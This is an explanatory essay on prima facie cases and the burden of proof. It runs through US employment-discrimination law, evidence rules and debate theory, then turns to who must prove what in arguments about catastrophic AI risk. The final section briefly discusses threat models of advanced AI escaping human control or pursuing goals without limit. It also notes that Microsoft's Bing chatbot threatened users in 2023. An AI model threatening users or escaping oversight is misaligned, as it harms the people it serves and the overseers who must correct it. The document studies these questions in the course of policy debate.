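# Prima facie cases and burden shifting in arguments about AI risk

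## What is a prima facie case, and what happens to the burden of proof once one is made?

A prima facie case is a body of evidence strong enough to establish a claim if nobody offers anything against it. The Latin means "at first sight". Courts use the idea to decide when an accusation needs an answer, and debate theory uses it too. Suppose a woman lends a friend her undamaged car, and the friend returns it with a dented door. The woman didn't see what happened, but if the friend offers no explanation, she can fairly conclude that the friend is responsible. If the friend replies that a shopping trolley rolled into the door in a car park, and has a photograph of the trolley, the question is open again, and the woman has to decide based on all the evidence.

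The friend in this story has to offer some answer, but does not have to prove that the trolley did it. People commonly call both duties "the burden of proof", but lawyers name them separately. The burden of production is the duty to produce enough evidence to keep an issue open. It can pass back and forth as each party answers the other. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker, and whoever bears it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

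The burden of proof is separate from the standard of proof, which is how convincing the evidence must be. In most civil suits, the claimant only has to show that the claim is more likely true than not, a standard American lawyers call "preponderance of the evidence". A criminal prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. A few civil matters, such as committing a patient to a mental hospital, require "clear and convincing" evidence, a standard between these two.

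### A discrimination claim, step by step

American employment law sets out in unusual detail how these burdens shift. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Employers who discriminate seldom put it in writing, so courts need a way to infer motive from circumstantial evidence. In *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court gave them a three-step procedure. McDonnell Douglas, an aircraft manufacturer, had laid off Green, a Black mechanic, and refused to rehire him after he joined a protest that blocked the roads to its plant with stalled cars.

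In a hypothetical case, the claimant, Nora Bell, is a Black warehouse worker who applies to become a shift supervisor at a freight depot. The advertised requirements are three years on the floor and a safety certificate. Bell has six years and the certificate. The depot rejects her and keeps interviewing people with the same qualifications.

Those facts match the model that the Court set out in 1973: the complainant belongs to a racial minority, applied and was qualified for a job the employer was trying to fill, and was rejected, after which the employer kept looking for people with similar qualifications. If Bell proves them by a preponderance of the evidence, she has her prima facie case. The U.S. Supreme Court called this burden "not onerous" in *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981), which refined the procedure. The facts rule out the most common innocent explanations,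 that the applicant was unqualified or that there was no vacancy, but none of them is direct evidence of motive. The court then presumes that the depot discriminated. This presumption is rebuttable, which means the court treats it as true until the other side produces enough evidence against it.

The depot now has to give its reason, supported by admissible evidence. Its manager testifies that Bell clocked in late eleven times in the past year, and produces the time sheets. A lawyer's argument would not be enough, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Burdine*. The manager's testimony meets the depot's burden of production, and the judge does not yet consider whether it is true.

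Bell can then try to show that the reason is a pretext, a cover for discrimination. Her best evidence is that the same time sheets show the white colleague whom the depot promoted was late nineteen times. In the mechanic's case, the U.S. Supreme Court considered this kind of comparison especially relevant. It wanted to know whether the company had kept or rehired white workers who had done things as serious as blocking the roads.

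| Step | What the party must do | What happens if that party is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Bell's prima facie case | Prove the basic facts by a preponderance | The depot wins without having to answer |
| The depot's reason | Produce admissible evidence of a lawful reason | Bell wins, provided the judge or jury believes her basic facts |
| Bell's proof of pretext | Persuade the judge or jury that discrimination was the real reason | The depot normally wins, though Bell can still rely on her earlier evidence and on cross-examination of the manager |

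If the depot says nothing at the middle step, it loses, because a prima facie case under Title VII requires a finding for the claimant unless the employer responds. Courts also use the phrase in a weaker sense, for evidence that only *permits* such a finding. A defendant who doesn't answer a case of this weaker kind runs a serious risk but may still win. The U.S. Supreme Court distinguished the two senses in a footnote to *Burdine* and chose the stronger one for Title VII.

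### What the employer has to prove

The lower courts had the most trouble with the depot's step. The 1973 opinion had described the company's stated reason as enough to ["discharge petitioner's burden of proof at this stage"], without specifying which burden it meant.

In *Burdine*, a Texas state agency had dismissed a woman and kept a man in the same division. The trial judge accepted the director's testimony that she and the two others he dismissed did not work well together. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit did not think this was enough. It held that the agency had to prove, by a preponderance of the evidence, both that its lawful reasons existed and that the man was better qualified. The appeals judges feared that an employer who only had to state a reason could make one up.

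The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected both requirements. An employer has to produce evidence from which a rational judge or jury could conclude that it did not discriminate, but it does not have to convince anyone that its stated reason was the real one. The burden of persuading the court that discrimination took place "remains at all times with the plaintiff", so only the burden of production shifts to the employer.

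The U.S. Supreme Court gave practical answers to the fear that employers would invent reasons. The employer's explanation must be specific enough for the worker to challenge. An employer that wants to win will usually try to prove its explanation anyway. The worker can also demand documents before trial and consult the files of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that investigates such complaints. These answers work well for Bell, who has the time sheets, but they help much less when an employer gives a reason that left no written record, such as a poor impression at interview.

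### When nobody believes the reason

A Missouri halfway house demoted and then fired Melvin Hicks, a Black shift commander, in 1984, soon after new supervisors took over. It cited the number and seriousness of his rule violations. The trial judge believed neither reason, finding that colleagues had committed worse violations and received lighter punishment, and that Hicks's supervisor had manufactured the final quarrel. The judge still ruled for the employer, because Hicks had proved a "crusade to terminate him" but had not proved that the motive was race rather than personal dislike.

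In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four that a worker does not automatically win a discrimination case when the court disbelieves every reason the employer gave. An appeals court had ruled that the worker does win, because such an employer is in no better position than one who gave no reason and would therefore lose. Justice Scalia's majority opinion answered that a court has to decide whether the employer has produced a reason before anyone weighs credibility, so production cannot depend on being believed. Once the employer has produced a reason, the presumption of discrimination created by the prima facie case "simply drops out of the picture", and the worker must prove discrimination. Disbelief of the employer's reason, together with the prima facie facts, may be enough to prove it.

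If Bell's judge decides that the manager invented the lateness story, the judge may infer that race was the real reason and rule for her with no further evidence. But the judge may instead conclude that the manager was hiding a grudge over a parking space, in which case Bell loses her Title VII claim.

Four justices dissented. They objected that the rule favours employers who give false evidence and makes the worker disprove every innocent reason that a judge might find "lurking in the record". Scalia replied that U.S. Supreme Court practice and ordinary procedure already treat a party who lies better than one who says nothing, at least at first. For example, a defendant who files an untruthful answer to a complaint avoids the automatic judgment that would follow from not answering. He added that Title VII gives a remedy for discrimination, not for perjury. If the burden of persuasion stays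 with the worker, the majority's logic is stronger, because disproving the employer's explanation does not prove discrimination. But the dissenters' practical objection still stands, since a worker can prepare for trial against the reason the employer gave and lose on one it never gave.

### Thayer, Morgan and Rule 301

The vanishing presumption in *Hicks* comes from an older dispute among scholars of evidence. James Bradley Thayer, whose 1898 treatise the Court had cited in *Burdine*, held that a presumption only forces the other side to produce evidence and disappears once they do. Lawyers call this the "bursting bubble" theory. Edmund Morgan, writing in the 1930s, argued that a presumption should shift the burden of persuasion itself, so that the opposing party must disprove the presumed fact.

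Suppose that after hearing all the evidence, Bell's judge thinks it exactly as likely as not that race was the reason. Bell loses under Thayer's account, because she still has the burden of persuasion, but the depot loses under Morgan's, because that burden has shifted to it. If the judge leans even slightly one way, both accounts give the same winner, so under the preponderance standard the choice between them matters only for ties. It matters far more under a stricter standard. If the party with the burden of persuasion had to reach 75 per cent, for example, that party would lose every case in which the judge's estimate fell between 25 and 75 per cent, so the choice between Thayer and Morgan would decide all those cases.

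US federal courts follow Thayer's view. Under Rule 301 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, *Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally*, the party facing a presumption must produce evidence to rebut it, but the burden of persuasion "remains on the party who had it originally". The Supreme Court's proposed draft took Morgan's view, according to the textbook chapter *Federal Rule 301*, but Congress changed it. Courts and commentators now read the enacted rule as essentially Thayer's.

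In a note that Laboratorium's *Splitting Hairs* (2004) reproduces, the congressional committee that settled the rule's text explained that once the presumption is gone, a judge cannot tell jurors they may *presume* the disputed fact but can tell them they may *infer* it from the facts proved. Bell's evidence about her qualifications and the open vacancy therefore still counts after the depot has answered, though it no longer compels a verdict.

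Rule 301 is also a default, which Congress can displace by statute. Some states have different rules. The Evidence Code compares the federal system with Florida's, which has one class of presumption that affects the burden of production and another that can shift the burden of persuasion.

### Where the defendant does have to persuade

Outside the law of presumptions, the defendant bears the burden of persuasion in a large class of cases called affirmative defences, where the defendant relies on a further fact that excuses or justifies what the claimant has proved.

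If the depot instead had a written rule against promoting anyone over fifty-five, Bell, who is fifty-eight, would not need to infer a motive, because the rule would be direct evidence of it. Under the federal age discrimination statute, the depot could defend itself by proving that age is a genuine qualification for the job. In *EEOC v. Electrolux Corp* (1985), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia described how the Supreme Court had applied this rule to the airline TWA, whose transfer policy explicitly treated captains differently because of their age. TWA had to show by a preponderance of the evidence that the age distinction was a genuine job qualification or part of a genuine seniority system, and it failed. A plausible reason would have been enough under *Burdine*, but here the captains would have won even if the evidence had been evenly balanced.

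### The framework since 2025

In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, had lost a promotion to a lesbian colleague and then her existing post to a gay man. The lower courts rejected her claim at the prima facie stage, holding that as a member of a majority group she also had to show "background circumstances" suggesting that her employer was the unusual kind that discriminates against the majority. On 5 June 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously struck down this requirement because Title VII protects "any individual" and makes no distinction between groups. The decision changed what some workers must show at the start but, as the law firm Woods Rogers noted in *One Year After Ames*, did not lower the ultimate burden of proof.

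In a footnote, the U.S. Supreme Court repeated that the burden of persuasion stays with the worker throughout, even though it had sometimes called the framework "burden-shifting" in its own cases. It also assumed there, without deciding, that the framework applies at summary judgment, when a judge can end a case before trial because the parties have no genuine dispute about any fact that matters.

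Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Gorsuch, wrote separately that he doubted it should. He argued that judges had made the framework up, with no basis in the text of Title VII, and had designed it for trials without a jury. Courts now use it mainly at summary judgment, where he thought its wording required too much of workers. A worker at that stage need only show a genuine dispute over whether the employer's reason is a pretext, but the framework's wording requires *proving* pretext by a preponderance of the evidence. In terms of the two burdens, his complaint is that courts require persuasion when the worker so far has only a burden of production. Sandra Sperino, a discrimination law scholar, also sees a problem at the employer's step. She told Bloomberg Government, in *Two Justices Back Critics of Pretext in Job Discrimination Test*, that courts give legal effect to employers' stated reasons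 without the support that the summary-judgment rule requires.

The Court has since turned down two related cases. In December 2025 it declined to hear *Huber v. Westar Foods*, which concerned whether courts go too far in making workers disprove the employer's reason to survive summary judgment, according to *The erosion of McDonnell Douglas* by the law firm Constangy. On 12 January 2026 it rejected the petition in *Licinio v. New York* to overrule McDonnell Douglas outright, without even calling for a response, according to JD Supra's *The U.S. Supreme Court Rejects the Opportunity to Overturn McDonnell Douglas*.

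When the Supreme Court declines to hear a case, it does not rule on the merits. The framework remains in place, and federal courts still disagree about whether they have to use it, as Employment Law Worldview reported in *Rethinking Summary Judgment in Employment Discrimination Litigation* (2026). The law review essay *Stripping Title VII Down to Its Bare Essentials* (2025) predicts that if the Court discards the framework, judges will dispose of far fewer claims at summary judgment, and more will settle or go to trial.

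## How did debate theory adopt the idea, and when is shifting the burden a fallacy?

Statutes and precedents settle who has to prove what in court, but nobody settles this before an ordinary argument, and people often disagree about the burden as much as about the subject. Richard Whately, an Anglican archbishop, addressed this problem in *Elements of Rhetoric*, a handbook on argument first published in 1828 and revised in later editions. Debate theory got its ideas of presumption and burden of proof from him, as Rutledge noted in *Government's Defense of the Status Quo* (2000).

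### Whately's fortress

Whately defined a presumption as a "pre-occupation of the ground". A claim with the presumption stands until someone gives a sufficient reason against it. He insisted that this was not a judgement of probability. The law presumes a prisoner innocent only in the sense that the accusers have to make their case. It does not hold that most prisoners are innocent, and a court that really took innocence for granted would have to release the prisoner at once.

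He thought every existing institution had a presumption in its favour. He was willing to suppose that most could be improved, but since "a change is not a good in itself", whoever wants a change has to argue for it. They should also show more than an inconvenience in the present arrangement, because the inconvenience matters only if a change for the better is possible.

Whately compared the side with the presumption to troops in a fortress, who could hold it against any attack but might lose if they marched out to fight in the open. Someone who faces a wholly unsupported accusation should deny it and challenge the accuser to prove it. If he instead gathers all the evidence he can for his innocence, it will probably fall short of certainty, and he may look guiltier than before.

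One presumption can overturn another. If a reformer wants to abolish a restriction, its defenders can say that the burden lies on whoever proposes a change. Whately's reformer answers that "every Restriction is in itself an evil", so its defenders have to show that it is necessary. Presumptions can also change over time. Whately argued that the first Christians had to give reasons for their new religion, but that in his England the burden lay on those who rejected it. This conclusion suited him as an archbishop, and it shows how far the rule favours whoever is already established. He did see a drawback for the established side. People who have never had to ask why they believe something look for reasons only when they meet an objection, and then wrongly suppose that they must answer every objection or give up the belief.

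### A prima facie case in a debate round

American school and college policy debate turned these ideas into something like rules. The affirmative team proposes a plan that falls under a set resolution, and the negative team usually defends the status quo. The affirmative's prima facie case must cover the "stock issues". MSDL's *Policy Debate*, a debate league's guide, lists three: a harm in the present system, a reason present policies are inconsistent with the plan (called "inherency"), and a plan that solves the harm. *Start Here* (McComas, Motter and colleagues, 2021), the National Speech & Debate Association's teaching guide, adds topicality, the requirement that the plan fall within the resolution.

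Suppose the resolution is that the state government should replace lead water pipes. The affirmative team shows that 4,000 homes have lead in their tap water, and that state law leaves the last stretch of pipe to homeowners, most of whom can't afford to replace it. It proposes that the state pay, and cites figures from towns where this worked. If the negative team doesn't respond, the affirmative wins.

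Suppose that the state has already funded a programme that will replace every pipe by next summer. The harm is real and the plan would work, but inherency is missing, so there is no reason to adopt the plan. Or suppose that the lead comes from old taps inside the houses. Then replacing the pipes would not remove it, and the affirmative has found a problem but no change that would improve things. If the tests found no lead, there is no harm to solve.

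In each case the negative team can win without a plan of its own. Rutledge explained that, by the usual convention, it can win even without compelling arguments, because the affirmative has not proved the resolution. McComas and colleagues give students a blunt version of this rule, "if they lose a stock issue, they lose the debate," to use against an off-topic plan.

Not all debaters accept this. *Fact Check*, from the coaching site Ethos Debate, objects that judges in homeschool debating vote against teams for failing a burden that nobody has justified. The objection is weak against harm and solvency, since there is little reason to adopt a plan that fixes nothing. It is stronger against a strict test of inherency. If the state's existing programme would take twenty years to replace the pipes, a plan that replaces them in five may well be worth adopting, but a judge applying the strict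 test might reject it.

Rutledge's complaint was about parliamentary debate, where the resolution changes every round and the team proposing it, called the government, has about fifteen minutes to prepare. Many of these resolutions don't call for change, but judges still expected the government to attack the status quo. Government teams were losing about 60 per cent of rounds at most major tournaments. Rutledge wanted judges to let the government defend the status quo where the wording allowed it, and relied on a distinction that the debate theorists Ehninger and Brockriede had drawn in 1963. An *artificial* presumption is an arbitrary rule for breaking ties, like baseball's rule that a tie goes to the runner. A *natural* presumption favours whatever already exists.

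Rutledge defended natural presumption by arguing that the smallest change is the safest choice. This goes further than Whately, who made no claim about probability. It is also sometimes false, as in the town with lead pipes, where leaving things alone is the dangerous option. The textbook chapter *Where Do I Begin in Argumentation?* is closer to Whately when it says that presumption describes what exists without judging its worth.

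### Four grounds for placing the burden

The status quo is one possible basis for assigning the burden of proof. People also assign it to whoever makes an assertion, holds the evidence, or would do more harm by being wrong.

Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster (2012), in *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness*, give everyday examples of the last two. Tax authorities ask taxpayers to document their income because taxpayers already have the records, and it would be wasteful for anyone else to look for them. To illustrate the consequences of error, they imagine a man who has come to clean his sibling's gutters and doesn't know whether the ladder is safe. With no good evidence either way, he should stay off it because a fall is much worse than dirty gutters, but he doesn't have to believe the ladder is unsafe. By contrast, a late driver at an unexpected fork in the road loses as much by wrongly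 turning left as by wrongly turning right, so neither turn needs stronger evidence.

The cost of error can also set the standard of proof. *The Uncertainty of Proof*, a 1976 article in the *Melbourne University Law Review*, works this out for criminal trials. Let P be the probability that the defendant is guilty, Dg the harm of acquitting a guilty person and Di the harm of convicting an innocent one. The expected harm of acquitting is P × Dg, and the expected harm of convicting is (1 − P) × Di. The jury should convict only if acquitting would do more expected harm, which means only if

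P > 1 / (1 + Dg/Di)

If convicting an innocent person is as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold for conviction is a 50 per cent probability of guilt. If it is ten times worse, the threshold rises to about 91 per cent.

The four grounds can place the burden of proof on different people in the same dispute. CAUL's open textbook chapter *The Burden of Proof and Arguments from Ignorance* presents an imagined argument with the manufacturer of a pesticide called NoMoreBugs about whether using it on tomato plants is bad for your health. Suppose shops have sold it for years, and a gardener says it makes people ill and wants it withdrawn from sale.

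| Ground | Who has to give reasons | What would reverse this |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever asserts | The gardener, who says the spray is harmful | The manufacturer claimed it was safe before anyone complained |
| Whoever would change the status quo | The gardener, who wants shops to stop selling it | The spray is new and not yet on sale |
| Whoever holds the evidence | The manufacturer, who has the laboratory results | The manufacturer ran no tests, and the gardener is a doctor with patients' records |
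| Whoever's error would cost more | The manufacturer, if illness is worse than losing some tomatoes | The spray protects a staple crop, and people would go hungry without it |

Saying "the burden of proof is on you" therefore settles little until the speaker explains which ground applies and why it outweighs the others. The rule about assertions is the least reliable of the four. "The spray is harmful" and "the spray is safe" are both assertions, so where the rule puts the burden depends on who spoke first and how they put it.

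### Earning a shift

Walton and Macagno (2010), in *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation*, borrow an example from the American evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore. A property owner wants an investor to put money into his property, and a rival opposes this. The investor will invest only if he learns that the property is profitable. The owner therefore has the burden of persuasion, which Wigmore called the risk of nonpersuasion.

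As Walton and Macagno continue the conversation, the owner reports that an expert town planner expects property values in the area to rise. The rival now has an argument to answer, and replies that the planner is the owner's brother-in-law. The owner admits this but says many other experts agree. Each argument shifts what Walton and Macagno call the local burden, which resembles the burden of production, while the global burden of convincing the investor stays with the owner. The rival could keep quiet from the start, but that would be risky because he can't tell how little it would take to convince the investor.

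The owner would commit a fallacy if he opened with "prove to me that it *won't* make money", because he would have offered no argument for his rival to answer. In CAUL's example, the pesticide manufacturer makes this mistake by treating the lack of proof that NoMoreBugs is harmful as proof that it is safe, which is an argument from ignorance. The gardener would be making one too if she said that the spray must be poisonous because nobody has proved it safe. But she could reasonably say that people shouldn't put it on food until someone has tested it. That is a claim about what to do, and the consequences of a mistake can support it even when nobody knows whether the spray is harmful.

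Demanding disproof is especially unhelpful when disproof is impossible. Aijaz and colleagues give the example of someone who claims the Crimean War was faked and can dismiss every historical document as part of the fake. We might learn something by asking this person for reasons, but almost certainly not by trying to refute the theory.

### When finding nothing is evidence

Textbooks have traditionally listed the argument from ignorance as a fallacy. The philosopher Douglas Walton, who published "Nonfallacious Arguments from Ignorance" in 1992, thought it was often reasonable. It is reasonable to conclude that something is false if we have no evidence for it and probably would have if it were true. For example, we can say that dinosaurs are extinct because people have explored most of the places where a living one could be and would have noticed it.

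The more likely a search was to find something if it were there, the more its failure should change our minds. Suppose a toxicologist thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that NoMoreBugs is harmful. A large trial would detect the harm 90 per cent of the time if it were there, and would give a false alarm 5 per cent of the time if it weren't. Before the trial, the chance that the spray was harmful and the trial would miss it was 0.20 × 0.10, or 0.02. The chance that it was harmless and the trial would find nothing was 0.80 × 0.95, or 0.76. If the trial finds nothing, the probability that the spray is harmful falls to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.76), or about 2.6 per cent.

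If the trial had been so small that it had only a 10 per cent chance of detecting the harm, the same calculation would give about 19 per cent, close to the toxicologist's starting estimate. The manufacturer could say "we tested it and found no evidence of harm" after either trial.

### Do burdens add anything to probabilities?

Once the toxicologist has a probability, and someone has worked out from what is at stake how low it must be before shops can sell the spray, a burden of proof seems to add nothing. The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford made a similar objection in "The Burden of Proof and Its Role in Argumentation" (2007). A court needs a threshold because it has to reach a verdict. But in many discussions people only want to know how strongly to believe something, and nothing special happens when their belief passes 50 or 90 per cent. Hahn and Oaksford thought that argument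 theorists had borrowed the burden of proof from law too quickly, and blamed Whately for starting the practice.

They drew on Richard Gaskins, whose *Burdens of Proof in Modern Discourse* (1992) argued that public debate increasingly relied on arguments of the form "I am right, because you cannot prove that I am wrong". When neither side can prove much, whoever places the burden on the other side wins. Gaskins thought that skilled advocates exploited this, and that the U.S. Supreme Court under Earl Warren had shifted burdens creatively to achieve social change. As Walton and Macagno recount, the legal scholar Ronald Allen replied in 1994 that arguing from ignorance is legitimate in court, because courts have to decide cases under uncertainty and everyone in a trial knows the standards of proof in advance. Allen's reply is a good defence of trials, but it doesn't apply to public arguments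 where nobody has agreed on a standard.

Aijaz and colleagues concede part of the objection. They separate the duty to *have* evidence from the duty to *offer* it, and compare the difference to that between needing a visa to be in a country and having to show it at the airport. They agree that if the only aim is to find the truth, the duty to have evidence falls equally on both sides, because whatever makes a claim more likely makes its denial less likely by the same amount. But people have limited time, and a discussion goes better if they have some idea of who should speak next. If a stranger says his name is Chris, for example, it would be silly to ask him to prove it, and anyone who doubts it should say why. They regard most rules about who must offer evidence as rough guides with exceptions.

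Walton and Macagno add that we can't tell whether an argument is relevant, or whether it is an argument from ignorance, unless we know what each side was supposed to prove. They admit that people in everyday arguments often haven't agreed on this, and suggest working it out from the context. This suggestion is less convincing, because each side may read the context in its own favour.

Burdens also matter when people start from different probabilities. Abrams suggests in *Reasonable Doubt and Reasonable Priors* that jurors deciding whether guilt is beyond reasonable doubt should ask whether at least one reasonable starting point, even one they don't share, would leave enough doubt. Suppose a second toxicologist, just as reasonable as the first, began with a 60 per cent chance that NoMoreBugs was harmful. After the large trial found nothing, her figure would be about 14 per cent, against 2.6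 per cent for her colleague. Suppose also that both agree shops should sell the spray only if the chance of harm is below 5 per cent, and that whoever has the burden must convince every reasonable person. The manufacturer can't convince the second toxicologist that the chance is below 5 per cent, and the gardener can't convince the first that it is above. The spray therefore comes off sale if the manufacturer has the burden and stays on sale if the gardener has it, even though the evidence and the threshold are the same.

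## Who should have to prove what about catastrophic AI risk?

Suppose a company is about to release an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A critic objects that advanced AI could kill millions of people. The company replies that nobody has proved this, and releases the agent. But the critic's claim was about advanced AI in general, and the company has treated the lack of proof for it as proof that its own agent is safe.

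People who argue about catastrophic AI risk (the risk of mass death or comparable harm, up to human extinction) often use three claims interchangeably.

| Claim | Who normally makes it | What remains possible if they can't prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI poses a catastrophic risk | People who warn about it | The risk is real, but nobody has good enough evidence yet |
| This system is safe to build or release | The developer | The system is harmless, but nobody has shown it |
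| The state should restrict it | Whoever wants the restriction | The system is dangerous, but the restriction wouldn't help |

Both sides substitute the claim about risk for the claim about law. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, objected that a California safety bill would make developers engage in "speculative fiction about imagined threats". The group disputed the claim about risk in order to defeat the claim about law, but a rule requiring safety tests might be worth having before the risk is proved. On the other side, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups wrote to the U.S. Senate in September about that summer's incidents with AI agents. Within two paragraphs, they move from the incidents to "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks" and then to binding federal standards, though each step needs its own argument.

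### The case for burdening developers

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the legal scholars Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue that developers should have to prove their systems are safe. They start from the precautionary principle, a family of rules under which lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone protection against serious harm. Strong versions require whoever proposes an activity to show that it is safe. They cite a judge's dissent about nuclear tests to support a strong version for AI.

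New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice (ICJ, 1995) to look again at French nuclear tests beneath two Pacific atolls. Judge Weeramantry, who dissented, pointed out that France held all the information about the tests and New Zealand had only "indirect or secondary information". The Court could ask New Zealand for a prima facie case of danger, or it could treat the danger as established unless France proved the tests safe. Weeramantry thought international law already allowed the Court to demand that proof from France, but he asked only for a prima facie case from New Zealand, and found that it had made one. According to *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Koroma* (Koroma, 1995), the majority dismissed the request because it fell outside the earlier judgment on which New Zealand relied.

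This is a weak precedent, and Druzin and colleagues admit that reversing the burden "has not yet received sufficient international support". They note that the same Court held in 2010, in a dispute over pulp mills, that a precautionary approach does not by itself reverse the burden of proof. They also offer a weaker reading, on which precaution permits but doesn't oblige states to restrict a technology before the science is settled.

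Weeramantry's point about information still holds, but it justifies only a burden of production on AI developers. France could have handed over its measurements, and a developer can likewise hand over test results and records of what its agents did. It makes sense to demand these from the only party that has them. But no developer has records that show whether a much more capable system would escape human control. Druzin and colleagues say states should not authorise AI products until someone fully understands their possible harms, including any existential threat. Taken literally, that would stop almost every release. Placing a burden of persuasion on developers needs a different justification, usually the harm that could result from a wrong decision.

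In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Price (2023) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we take it seriously. Emergency rooms admit many people who turn out not to be having heart attacks, because sending home someone who is having one would be much worse. NASA managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure per Space Shuttle launch, and commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights. Price suggests the aviation figure as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI that might threaten the whole species. Anyone who wants to set the danger aside therefore has to meet an extremely high standard of proof.

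In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio similarly wants "very strong evidence before concluding there is nothing to worry about", since nobody knows how to ensure that an AI system smarter than people would behave as its developers intend. Some people in online debates about AI safety also argue that only a small fraction of the goals such a system could have are compatible with human welfare, so whoever expects things to go well by default should explain why. Their opponents reply that nobody understands the range of possible goals well enough to say how small that fraction is, and that the argument assumes the system would pursue its goals without limit.

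Price and Bengio mainly discuss whether to take the risk seriously. A low standard of proof is easy to defend for that question, because studying a danger is a small sacrifice compared with suffering it. Banning a system is a much larger sacrifice than studying it, so a case strong enough to justify research may be too weak to justify a ban.

### The case for burdening those who warn

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), by the AI researchers Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues, asks what would have to happen before extinction by a rogue superintelligent AI became a realistic threat. They say that species have wiped out others by competing for resources, hunting, or changing the environment. An AI could compete with us only if mines, power plants, chip factories and shipping all ran without people. It could hunt us only if it controlled weapons of mass destruction. They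 think these developments would be slow or visible enough to serve as "checkpoints" at which people could intervene. Until we approach one, anyone who wants to make extinction a global priority has to explain why it deserves attention that would otherwise go to surveillance, job losses or climate change.

Their checkpoints help only if people notice them and act. Richards and colleagues also concede that flawed AI of ordinary intelligence could play a part in the deaths of millions, for example through an automated nuclear weapons system. Mass death is a catastrophe even if humanity survives it, so they accept a version of the general claim about risk and reject only the one about rogue superintelligence.

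The Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object to numerical estimates of the risk of extinction by AI. A forecaster can justify a probability from similar past events, a reliable theory, or a good record of prediction. For asteroid strikes, we have thousands of small impacts and some well-understood physics. For extinction by AI, we have no similar events and no such theory, and a forecaster's record is little help with very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1 per cent. With a common scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell with confidence which was better.

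Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden on people who want restrictions, because they think a state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This argument is about the third claim, and they still favour policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. But they predict that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. One of their readers reasonably asked how they could know this if forecasts are so unreliable. Hickman (2024), who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for rare events can be useful for policy.

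Defenders of "permissionless innovation", such as the policy analyst Adam Thierer, would generally let people build and sell new technology until someone shows that it causes serious harm. Druzin and colleagues quote several writers who take this side on AI. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin warned in 2019 that precaution would limit innovation and slow economic growth. John McGinnis argued in 2022 that the benefits of AI are certain, while experts disagree about whether AI poses an existential risk at all, so regulators should wait until they know more.

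McGinnis drew on *Laws of Fear*, in which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticised the precautionary principle. But Sunstein thought a large margin of safety made sense for potential catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability. Narayanan and Kapoor also start from the premise that nobody can assign a probability, but they draw nearly the opposite conclusion. Better forecasting would not settle the disagreement, because Sunstein was asking how to avoid the worst outcome, while Narayanan and Kapoor are asking what a state needs before it may restrict people.

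### Rules that produce evidence

If regulators wait for better evidence, someone has to produce it. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that a high standard of evidence can keep regulators ignorant. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what went wrong. A good record can also mislead people. Before the *Challenger* disaster, nine successful launches made engineers less attentive to warnings.

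Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules supply the missing evidence. They list fifteen process rules, including registering advanced models with the government, reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

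They also compare calls for more evidence about AI with the tobacco industry's tactics in the 1960s, and report that one such call had seventeen authors, five of whom had undisclosed industry ties. Those ties are a good reason to check the call's claims carefully, but they don't make the claims false. The distinction between the two kinds of rule is more useful. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the risk is tiny, and incident reporting plausibly qualifies. But some process rules require much more work than others. Registering a model takes some paperwork, whereas an independent risk assessment may take months of skilled work, so it needs a stronger case.

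### What each mistake would cost

The reasoning behind the threshold for criminal convictions also works for AI systems. Let p be the probability that a system is dangerous, B the loss from blocking a safe system, and L the loss from releasing a dangerous one. Blocking is better when

p > B / (B + L)

If releasing a dangerous system would be 99 times as bad as blocking a safe one, blocking is better whenever the probability of danger exceeds 1 per cent. So someone who thinks a system is 98 per cent likely to be safe should still want to block it.

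The formula sets a threshold for action but is not evidence that the danger is real. A critic who shows that L is enormous lowers the probability needed to justify a block, but still has to give some reason to think the actual probability is that high. If L were infinite, any probability above zero would be enough, and the formula would become a version of Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. Richards and colleagues accuse those who prioritise extinction risk of reasoning this way. Bengio replies that the losses need not be infinite and that the probabilities aren't tiny, since the median AI researcher in a 2023 survey gave a 5 per cent chance of extinction-level harm.

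The formula is hard to apply when the probabilities are unreliable. Narayanan and Kapoor report that in a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38 per cent among people with a strong forecasting record. These figures cover all AI, not any one system, but if we use them for illustration, they fall on opposite sides of the 1 per cent threshold. The two medians lead to opposite decisions for any L between about 32 and 262 times B. Within that range, the formula can't determine the decision, so the result depends on who has to persuade whom.

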